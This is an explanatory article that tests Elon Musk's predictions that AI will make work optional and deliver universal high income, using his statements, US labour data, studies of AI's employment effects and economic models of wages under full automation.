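# Elon Musk's predictions that AI will make jobs optional and bring universal high income

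## What did Musk predict, and by when?

Elon Musk runs Tesla, a carmaker, and SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI. Since November 2023 he has predicted that AI and robots will do all work, that people will hold jobs only if they want to, and that everyone will receive a "universal high income" (UHI), his term for an income that buys a high standard of living. He has repeated the forecast, in varying words, to a British prime minister, to podcast hosts and at the White House. The early versions had no date, but by mid-2026 he was giving 2036 as the date for only part of the forecast.

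Musk's companies gain if investors expect machines to take over work, because Tesla is building humanoid robots and SpaceX owns the developer of the chatbot Grok. After an interview with him in July 2026, The Economist wrote in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". It still judged his predictions worth taking seriously because he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future.

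### The conversation with Rishi Sunak

Musk set out the idea on 2 November 2023 in a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom. They spoke at Lancaster House in London, as The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) confirms. Sunak had just closed the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, and people often place the conversation there by mistake. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, reported that Sunak returned to London for the conversation.

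When Sunak asked how AI would affect jobs, Musk answered that AI would be the first thing smarter than the smartest people. "There will come a point where no job is needed," he said. Anyone who wanted a job for personal satisfaction could have one, but "the AI will be able to do everything".

"No job is needed" can mean that the economy no longer needs workers to produce things or that people no longer need jobs to live, and Musk shifted from one meaning to the other. A factory that runs without staff is an example of the first, but it doesn't show how its former staff would pay their rent. Most of the later argument about his forecast depends on this difference.

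Musk gave no date. According to The Hindu, he told Sunak that it was hard to tell when jobs would no longer be needed. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where 'no job is needed'* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him as saying that AI was growing in capability "by perhaps five or tenfold per year". Musk did not say how he measured capability, so nobody can check the figure.

Sunak was uneasy and replied, "I'm someone who believes work gives you meaning." The Independent reported that he then asked where people would get their drive and purpose if AI replaced them. He preferred to describe AI as a "co-pilot" for workers. ITV's *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time when 'no job is needed'* (2023) quoted Musk as saying that finding meaning in life would be one of the challenges of the future. Musk still thought the change was "probably a good thing", because many jobs are uncomfortable,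 dangerous or tedious and, he said, a computer would not mind doing them. He also compared AI to a genie that grants wishes, and said stories about genies usually end badly.

### From basic income to high income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, set near the cost of basic needs. *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (Morris, 2016) reported on a November 2016 CNBC interview in which Musk said he expected automation to lead to a UBI. He continued to support the idea publicly for several years. At Lancaster House, he changed his prediction, saying, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income."

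Universal basic income (UBI) is a policy with a set payment, so anyone can calculate its total cost and ask where the money will come from. Universal high income (UHI), as Musk uses the term, is a result in which everyone lives well. *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone* (Hilotin, 2026) draws a similar contrast, describing UBI as a financial floor, while Musk expects machines to produce so much that the economy can give everyone a far higher standard of living. Musk has never named an amount for UHI, and The Hindu noted in 2023 that he did not explain how it would work.

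Musk told Sunak that the new income would be "an equalizer" because everyone would have access to the technology. That argument works for services AI can deliver through a screen, such as legal advice or tutoring, where an extra user costs little. It is weaker for housing, food and care. A tenant with a free and brilliant AI adviser still has to pay rent, and access to a model doesn't give anyone ownership of the robots or the land.

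His later descriptions of UHI differ from this one. In an interview in early 2026 he spoke, according to Fortune, of a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income", which sounds more like the end of scarcity than a payment. In July 2026 he told The Economist that the US Treasury should send people cheques, an idea he had already posted in April. He has therefore used the term to mean cheap access to AI, unlimited goods and government money, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

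### The benign scenario

In May 2024, Musk told VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, by video link that in what he called a benign scenario, one in which advanced AI does not harm humanity, "probably none of us will have a job". He put the chance of that scenario at about 80%. The quote circulates without the condition he attached to it.

If the benign scenario has a probability of 80%, and joblessness within it is only "probable", say 50% to 100%, then the chance of a benign world without jobs is between 40% and 80%. Musk was leaving roughly a 20% chance of something much worse. Jobs could disappear in that case too, but a high income would be unlikely. The chance of universal high income is therefore at most about 80%, while the chance that jobs disappear could be higher.

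In Paris, Musk repeated a worry he had voiced in London, asking what would give life meaning if computers and robots did everything better than people. He had no firm answer, and the only one he has suggested since is that people will treat work as a hobby.

### The first deadlines

Musk put dates on his prediction in November 2025, when he told a US-Saudi investment forum that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. That means between late 2035 and late 2045. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, reports that Musk also said money would become irrelevant in the same period.

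He said much the same on 30 November 2025 to Nikhil Kamath, an Indian investor who hosts the podcast *People by WTF*. The Singju Post (2025), which published a transcript, summarised the claim as work becoming optional "in the coming decades". Business Chief's *Elon Musk: The Era of Optional Working* reported a shorter deadline, less than 20 years, for the end of money. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) relates Musk's reasoning that money is a database for allocating labour. On this view, wages steer people towards the tasks that others want done. Once AI and robots can meet every human need, there is no labour left to allocate, and "money disappears as a concept".

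In the early 2026 Fortune interview, Musk said that AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", his phrase for physical work. He also predicted that within five years AI would help people get better medical care than is available to anyone now. Both claims are easier to test than a forecast for the 2040s.

In June 2026, as SpaceX's stock-market listing made him a trillionaire, Musk again predicted that money "will stop being relevant". *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives his reason: the output of goods and services will far outgrow the money supply, and prices will fall.

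### The Economist interview

Musk gave the most detailed version in July 2026, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him at a Tesla factory in Texas. Asked to describe the world in ten years, he said he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years (around 2031) and to be far beyond it by 2036. By then, he said, AI could do everything better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps".

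Musk predicted that AI would take over jobs done at a computer or on a phone first, and "very soon". He said AI already writes software better than 90% of professional engineers and will reach "Stockfish level", where humans can't compete. Stockfish is a chess program that could beat the world's best player even when running on a phone. Physical jobs would follow later because they need robots. When Beddoes objected that humanoid robots were not yet capable enough for assembly work, Musk agreed and said that a large AI model would direct each robot, which would serve as little more than the model's hands.

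In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk gave a date for when money will stop mattering, but not for when work will become optional. Beddoes had set a ten-year horizon in her opening question, and when she asked how his companies would earn any money in that world, he replied, "Money won't matter in 2036." On jobs, he said only that he had often predicted that work would be optional, and compared it to gardening, which some people do even though shops sell perfect vegetables. Beddoes then restated his view as a world in which machines could do nearly every job better "within 10 years", and he did not dispute this. In its own article on the interview, the magazine wrote more cautiously that machines would "eventually" make human work optional. Musk seems to expect that to happen around 2036 as well.

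In 2025, Musk gave a range of 2035 to 2045 for his prediction about money. He later replaced it with a single year near the start of that range. He offered no new argument for the earlier date, although he said that AI breakthroughs were now arriving almost every week.

He again attached a condition, saying the age of abundance would come "assuming that there's not World War III". He no longer gave odds for AI turning out well. Beddoes reminded him that in 2025 he had put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, close to the 20% he had left for a bad outcome at VivaTech, and asked whether he still thought so. He said the risk was "not zero" and, when she pressed him, talked about the heat death of the universe. According to the summary attached to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a second transcript of the interview, he maintained the 10 to 20% figure, but in the exchange itself only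 Beddoes gives that number.

The idea of Treasury cheques fits badly with two other things Musk said in the interview. If money has no use in 2036, then a cheque has no use either, and "high income" can only mean free access to goods. Musk partly conceded this by saying that people would need money "between now and then". The cheques would then cover the years in which machines are taking jobs and prices still matter, which he called "a bumpy road". He also thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years, and hoped that the AI would have good values and want people to prosper. But a Treasury that sends out cheques is a human institution carrying out a political decision. If AI is in charge by 2036, the income depends on what the AI chooses to do, so the prediction assumes the benign scenario of 2024 without stating it.

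### "Jobs have always changed"

On 29 September 2026, Musk joined President Donald Trump and other technology executives in front of reporters outside the West Wing. He spoke for about a minute and a half, by the timings in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). He said the most likely outcome was an age of abundance with a universal high income, and that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present could get, including himself. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare than Elon Musk gets* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a reporter then called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," and that Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed."

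To support this, he pointed out that "computer" was once a job title, that whole buildings of people calculated bank interest by hand until digital machines took over, and that nobody wants that work back. Sri (2026), a user's note on the publishing site Substack, quotes him concluding in a video clip that there will be "an evolution of roles". The note is weak evidence for his exact words, but *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports him saying that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. Hilotin read him as suggesting that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition, which goes further than Musk's quoted words.

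The story about human computers that Musk told at the White House can fit the claim that AI will do everything if it describes only the next few years, since jobs may change for a while and then become unnecessary. When he told the same story to The Economist in July, he added a qualification that he left out at the White House, that the pace of change is "radically accelerated" this time.

But this does not work as an answer to the reporter. The clerks who lost their calculating work could move to other jobs because the new machines did only arithmetic, which left plenty that only people could do. Under Musk's forecast, no such work would remain, since AI will do any job "better than any person can do that job". The precedent is reassuring only if his forecast is wrong or still far off. His theory implies a different answer, that people without jobs will have the high income he had promised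 moments before. Instead he gave the more familiar reassurance, which people have also offered in every earlier wave of automation.

In October 2026 a clip spread online in which Musk says that AI will take over desk jobs "like lightning" while skilled trades last longer. International Business Times UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026) identifies the clip as an old recording, so it does not show that he changed his mind after the White House.

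| Date and occasion | Claim | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016, CNBC | Automation will lead to a UBI | None | None stated |
| 2 November 2023, Lancaster House | AI can do everything; no job is needed; UHI replaces UBI | None; "hard to tell" | AI "most likely" a force for good |
| May 2024, VivaTech | Probably nobody will have a job | None | Benign scenario, about 80% likely |
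| November 2025, US-Saudi forum | Work optional, money irrelevant | 10 to 20 years (2035 to 2045) | Continued progress in AI and robotics |
| 30 November 2025, Kamath podcast | Work optional; money disappears | Under 20 years for money | AI and robots can meet all human needs |
| Early 2026, interview in Fortune | AI can already do half or more of non-physical jobs; better medical care for all | Now; five years for medical care | None stated |
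| July 2026, The Economist | AI better at every job; work optional; money irrelevant; UHI | 2036 for money; none of its own for optional work | No third world war |
| 29 September 2026, White House | Abundance and UHI; jobs will change | None | "Most likely" outcome |

### Three claims, three tests

Musk usually delivers the forecast in one breath, but it contains separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

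Economists use "full automation" to mean that machines can do every task in the economy at least as well and as cheaply as people. Musk's claim that machines will be able to do all work covers quality but not cost, so a robot that fits kitchens perfectly at ten times a fitter's wage would satisfy it without putting any fitter out of work. The claim would be confirmed if employers could buy machine labour for any occupation, including plumbing and nursing, at or below the going wage and with equally good results. If large occupations still fail that test at the end of 2036, the version he gave The Economist is wrong. The version he gave Sunak has no date, so no missed deadline can refute it. Anyone judging the predictions should also decide beforehand whether "being human" exempts priests, athletes and others whom customers want to be people, because otherwise any failure could be excused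 as an exemption.

Employment totals are a poor guide for judging Musk's prediction. Firms adopt new tools slowly, so people may keep jobs that machines could already do, and a recession can eliminate jobs even if AI plays no part.

Musk's claim that nobody will need a job can be tested by looking at people with no job, no savings and no relative to support them. He is right if they live about as well as people who work, and if most people who leave work do so by choice. Mass unemployment would count against him, because someone who is looking for a job evidently needs one. The claim has until late 2045 to come true, on the widest reading of his 2025 range. It could come true without full automation if a rich enough country decided to pay for it, and state pensions already do something similar for older people.

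The promise of a high income for everyone is the hardest to test, because Musk has set no amount and anyone testing it must choose one. A reasonable threshold would be that the poorest tenth of the population can afford what a middle-income household buys today. Musk's own standard at the White House was stricter in one respect. He promised better medical care to everyone "in the world", so a programme limited to Americans would not meet it. A rise in average income would be weak evidence, because the owners of the machines could collect most of the gain. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who shares much of Musk's optimism about the technology, expressed a similar reservation days after The Economist published its interview. In a post that Lichtenberg quotes, he wrote that money will not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

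## Has AI begun to make jobs unnecessary?

Musk told Sunak in November 2023 that a time would come when no job was needed. That month, 80.7% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job, according to FRED's *Employment-Population Ratio* (2024), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The share was also 80.7% in November 2026, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). Economists favour this measure because most people in this age group have left education and few have retired, so an ageing population barely affects it.

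In those three years, AI advanced from chatbots that could draft an email to agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Employment statistics reflect only how employers have used these tools.

### The official figures

The other main US measures have hardly moved either.

| Measure (United States) | November 2023 | Late 2026 | If work were becoming optional |
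|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 4.0% (November) | Low, since few people would be looking for a job |
| People aged 25 to 54 in work | 80.7% | 80.7% (November) | Falling, because people chose to leave |
| Average working week, private sector | 34.4 hours | 34.4 hours (November) | Falling, because people chose shorter weeks |
| Real hourly pay, in 1982–84 dollars | $11.11 | $11.26 (October) | Up or down; people without jobs would need a good income from elsewhere |

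The unemployment rate is a poor measure of whether AI is making work optional, as Musk predicts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) doesn't count people who want a job as unemployed unless they have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start. Someone who has enough to live on and stops looking therefore drops out of the count. If work were optional, unemployment could be close to zero even if half of adults had no job.

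A rise in unemployment would count against Musk's prediction whatever caused it, because the people looking for work would still need jobs. Work would look more optional if the number of people without jobs grew while the number who wanted one shrank. In August 2026, 5.7 million Americans who neither had a job nor were looking for one said in the bureau's survey that they wanted a job.

A shorter working week is good news only for people who chose it. In August, 4.4 million Americans were working part time because they couldn't get full-time hours. The average week was the same length in November 2026 as in November 2023, at 34.4 hours. The 2023 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2024), and the 2026 figure is from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the bureau's data.

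Pay rose slightly faster than prices between November 2023 and October 2026. Average hourly pay increased 11%, from $34.23 to $38.00, while consumer prices rose a little under 10%. The real gain was about 50 cents an hour at October 2026 prices. This comparison is approximate because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised its series since 2024. More recently, real hourly pay fell 0.5% in the year to September 2026, according to the bureau's *Real Earnings* (2026).

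These wage figures don't measure the income Musk promises to people without jobs. But most working-age households still live on pay, and its buying power has grown by less than half a percent a year since he made the promise.

### The weak jobs report of November 2026

In the latest monthly report, US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year.

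Berger argues that the apparent drop of a million people in the labour force is probably an artefact. Each January the bureau adopts new population estimates but doesn't revise the earlier months, so a comparison across January mixes two population counts. In an experimental series the bureau publishes to correct for this, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year, down from more than a million the year before. A real drop of a million would have been evidence for Musk if people had stopped working or looking for work because they no longer needed to.

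That slowdown also explains much of the weak hiring. When few new workers arrive, unemployment can hold steady or fall even if employers add very few jobs. Berger attributes the shortage mainly to immigration policy and considers an occasional month of job losses normal. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs.

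Readers who suspect AI is eliminating jobs could still worry about the report's finding that 28% of people unemployed in November had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger attributes the increase to a fall in the number of people with shorter spells of unemployment. The number out of work for 15 weeks or more has stayed flat, so the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of a smaller total.

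### Young workers in exposed occupations

A national average can hide a large effect on a small group. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of such an effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or speed up.

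Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6 to 9%. The fall was largest among young software developers, whose employment dropped nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

The three economists compared workers within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm equally, such as a few bad years at companies with many programmers. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations still fell 13% relative to employment of those in the least exposed. The losses appeared mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and much less where they use it to help with their own work. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than cutting their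 pay.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. But their earnings and hours changed by about the same amount as those of workers who didn't use them, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than 1%. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law is unlikely to explain the result.

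The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, checks whether Americans are moving between occupations faster than usual. Martha Gimbel and colleagues describe the method in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They calculate how much each occupation's share of all workers has changed since a starting date, add up the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total to get an index. If clerks fall from 10% to 7% of workers and nurses rise from 5% to 8%, the index is 3 points, because 3% of workers would have to switch back to restore the old mix.

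By the autumn of 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, the mix of occupations had changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. Part of that change had begun before ChatGPT existed. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had stayed about the same.

### Why the studies can all be right

These results can all be true, even though they look contradictory. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 are a tenth of the workforce and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations. Young workers in those occupations would then be 2% of all workers. If that group shrank by 13%, total employment would fall by about a quarter of one percent, which would be hard to detect in an index of the whole economy.

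The studies also measure different things. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly followed people who already had jobs, so they could miss the effect on a firm that keeps its workers but stops hiring. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum studied résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 US firms. They found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring fewer juniors rather than by laying them off.

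Rising interest rates are the main alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by July 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while rates were rising. Technology firms had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap, and they would have cut back with or without AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* compares workers within the same firm, which removes any effect of interest rates that fell equally on all of a firm's workers. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates if higher rates made companies cut junior programmers first, which is plausible because they had just hired too many. Either explanation fits the finding that older workers in the same occupations did well.

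The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the first Stanford data ended in July 2025, before AI agents could do a day's programming. Finding no effect from chatbots in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about how agents affect jobs in 2026.

Later research has so far followed the same pattern. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that unemployment had not risen systematically among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but that hiring of young people into exposed occupations might have slowed. In December 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, summarized recent research as finding no mass unemployment, but more job cuts at large firms that adopt AI and a bigger effect on people early in their careers.

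AI has probably made it harder for some graduates to get a first job, but its effect on everyone else still seems too small to measure reliably. This slightly supports Musk's claim that machines will take over desk work first, but not his claim that people won't need jobs. A graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer still needs an income and has probably applied for other jobs.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

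Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October and the highest November figure since 2022 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of those cuts, or 28%, 中财网 reported from the same count. That was more than 16 times October's number. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. They have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since Challenger began tracking it as a separate reason in 2023.

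Total job cuts fell even as the number attributed to AI rose. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Much of that drop came from government, where cuts fell 92%, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794. But technology firms announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than in the same months of 2025.

Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that the employers who cite AI now include "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, for all reasons, more than in any month of the 2008 financial crisis. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030.

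Attributions of job cuts to AI rely on what employers choose to say in public, and employers have reasons to name AI. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, looks better to investors if it presents the cuts as modernisation. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that a credible plan has to name the work that AI will change. Procter & Gamble's plan at least names a part of the business, but many announcements are vaguer.

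The count can also be too low. It leaves out graduates who were never hired and clerks who weren't replaced when they retired, and *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* suggests that most of the early effect comes from this kind of reduced hiring. Some employers may also prefer to say "restructuring", because blaming AI angers staff and customers. The count is also of planned cuts, so one announced in November 2026 may happen in 2029 or never.

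Even if AI caused all the 2026 job cuts attributed to it, they would affect fewer than one in a thousand American workers. About 164 million Americans have jobs, based on November's unemployment figures.

Musk said early in 2026 that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve physical work. The low count doesn't refute him, because an AI system that can do a clerk's tasks won't replace the clerk until the employer has reorganised the office around it and decided who is responsible for its mistakes. Procter & Gamble has allowed about four years to make this kind of change in one part of the company. If that pace is typical, employment figures will trail what AI can do by several years, so a stable labour market in 2026 is only weak evidence about employment in 2036.

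### Robots and physical work

Musk's claim covers desk work and also physical work such as installing kitchens, lifting patients and packing boxes. He expects humanoid robots to do the physical work, but Tesla's robot, Optimus, is well behind the schedule he set.

On Tesla's earnings call in January 2025, Musk said the company's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He thought it would probably fall short, but he was confident it would build several thousand and expected them to be doing useful work by December. On the January 2026 call, he said that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way. He also announced that Tesla would stop making two of its car models and use their production space in California to build Optimus, with an eventual goal of a million robots a year. In July 2026, he conceded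 to The Economist that humanoids were still not capable enough for assembly work.

By Musk's account, Tesla had not put the robot to serious use even in its own factories, where the company controls the layout and can choose the easiest tasks. Work in homes and on building sites is much harder. His missed targets are a reason to discount his dates for physical work more heavily than his dates for software, though they don't prove that the robots won't come.

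Other companies have got further. In November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. If each part counts as one attempt, a robot that handles one part a minute would fail between two and three times an hour. A factory could accept that if the robot detected its own mistakes, or if one person could look after several robots, but it would still need that person.

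Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran a test the same month that is more relevant to Musk's plan to have a large AI model direct each robot. It had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a general-purpose model, and it means that the idea works in principle. But the model still failed 39% of the time, and outside a simulation such failures could damage objects or injure people.

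A success rate also doesn't measure speed. An employer has little reason to buy a packing robot that is as accurate as a person but a third as fast, unless it is very cheap.

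## If machines can do every job, will people still need to work?

Most people would still need an income, and full automation would not by itself give them one. Although the economy would become far richer, someone who owns no machines, land or shares would have only their labour to sell, and employers would pay no more for it than a machine costs to do the same work. Economists disagree about how low wages would go and about when machines could do every job.

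### The amount of work is not fixed

The standard reply to predictions like Musk's is that the amount of work to be done isn't fixed. Economists call the belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. If a machine starts doing half of a firm's work, prices fall or profits rise, and people spend the difference on other things, which somebody has to make. New technology also creates new kinds of work.

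This refutes the idea that machines cause lasting unemployment simply because the work runs out. Musk makes a different claim, that machines will do the new work too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) explain how that could happen. They split jobs into small tasks and argue that a new job usually recombines old tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, was new, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the result, judging it and trying again. A machine that can do each of those tasks can do the new job as soon as it appears.

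### Comparative advantage and its limit

There is a better reply, which works even if machines are better than people at everything. The economist David Ricardo argued two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Each should do the work for which it gives up least, which economists call its comparative advantage. Suppose a machine and a person can produce the following in an hour:

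| | Reports | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up half a report. If the machine spends one hour writing instead of cooking, it makes four fewer meals and writes 20 more reports. The person can replace those meals by spending two hours cooking instead of writing, which means writing two fewer reports. The number of meals stays the same and there are 18 more reports, so the person still has useful work.

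But the wage for that work depends on the price of machine time. An hour of the person's cooking saves half an hour of machine time, so nobody will pay more for it than that half hour costs. If a machine rents for $60 an hour, the cook can earn at most $30 an hour. If the rent falls to $4, the cook can earn at most $2 an hour, or $320 for a 160-hour month.

An hour's work still buys the cook two meals, because the price of a meal has fallen from $15 to $1. But cheap machines don't make more land, so rent may not fall with it. If a flat still costs $1,000 a month, the cook could easily afford it on the old monthly wage of $4,800 but can't on $320. A skilled report writer loses even more. If an hour of writing used to buy ten meals because few people could do it well, the writer's best option now is to cook for the equivalent of two meals an hour.

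Ricardo's argument shows that everyone's time has some use, but the work may not pay enough to live on. That risk is greater with machines than with foreign workers because factories can keep building more machines.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh model a race between automation and the growth of capital, meaning machines, factories and equipment. In their model, the economy needs many tasks that complement one another, so more of one is worth little without more of the rest. Each year machines can do more of these tasks, and on those tasks a machine and a worker are interchangeable. Only people can do the others. Meanwhile, saving adds to the stock of capital.

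Workers earn more than machines as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Beyond that point there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some have to compete with machines directly, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns.

With equal amounts of capital and labour, the threshold comes when machines can do 50% of tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it comes at about 91%. In one example with that ten-to-one ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon afterwards fall by about 85%. So steady or rising pay partway through automation, such as American workers had in 2026, is poor evidence of where wages will end up.

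Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios in which capital grows over time. Two end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
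| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, so output doubles roughly every four years. The parameters imply that wages settle almost two-thirds below their starting level.

These results depend on what else is scarce. If AI also speeds up research, better technology makes workers more productive and wages can rise again after the collapse. But if production needs land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of such resources, wages peak after about ten years. Korinek and Suh consider both effects likely but don't combine them in one model, so the net result is unknown.

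### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, but it can grow without more "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. Under these assumptions, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

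If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from each unit. Workers earn what their labour saves in computing costs, just as the cook earned the price of half a machine-hour. Their part of national income, the labour share, is H / (Q + H). The size of the population limits H but nothing limits Q, so the labour share tends to zero.

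Restrepo gives no date for his result, and his figures suggest it could be a long way off. He cites estimates that matching a human brain takes 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform 10^21. By those estimates, eight billion brains would have thousands to millions of times the capacity of all computers. Computers could catch up much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

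Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Any group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers have to pay them at least that much. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But workers who left would need farmland and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for both. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, because AI would help expand those supplies. His finding applies only to total wages, so particular workers can still lose most of their pay.

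This seems to contradict the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that had no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start from a modern wage, which existing machines have already raised. In their basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation.

Both papers assume Musk's first claim, that machines will be able to do all work, but don't reach his third, that everyone will have a high income. Korinek and Suh assume a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. If one household owned the capital and another did the work, the first would collect nearly all of the growth and the second would get only the low wage. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing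 power, and he raises a universal income or public ownership of computing as ways to spread it.

### Work that people want from other people

The exception Musk made for "being human" could matter a great deal for wages. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society may reserve for people even when machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing.

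Restrepo doubts that the human touch protects most care work. He imagines an AI doctor that diagnoses sick children better than any person can. Few parents would turn it down because it isn't human. Positions of trust may not be safe either. Korinek and Suh note that if AI judges proved fairer and more consistent, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people who make more mistakes.

The exception is stronger where customers pay specifically for a person to do something. People still watch human chess champions, for example, although programs play better. Restrepo expects live performance and hospitality to remain human because they are costly to replicate, but he also expects that cost to cap their wages. The cap disappears if customers won't accept any machine, however good, as a substitute.

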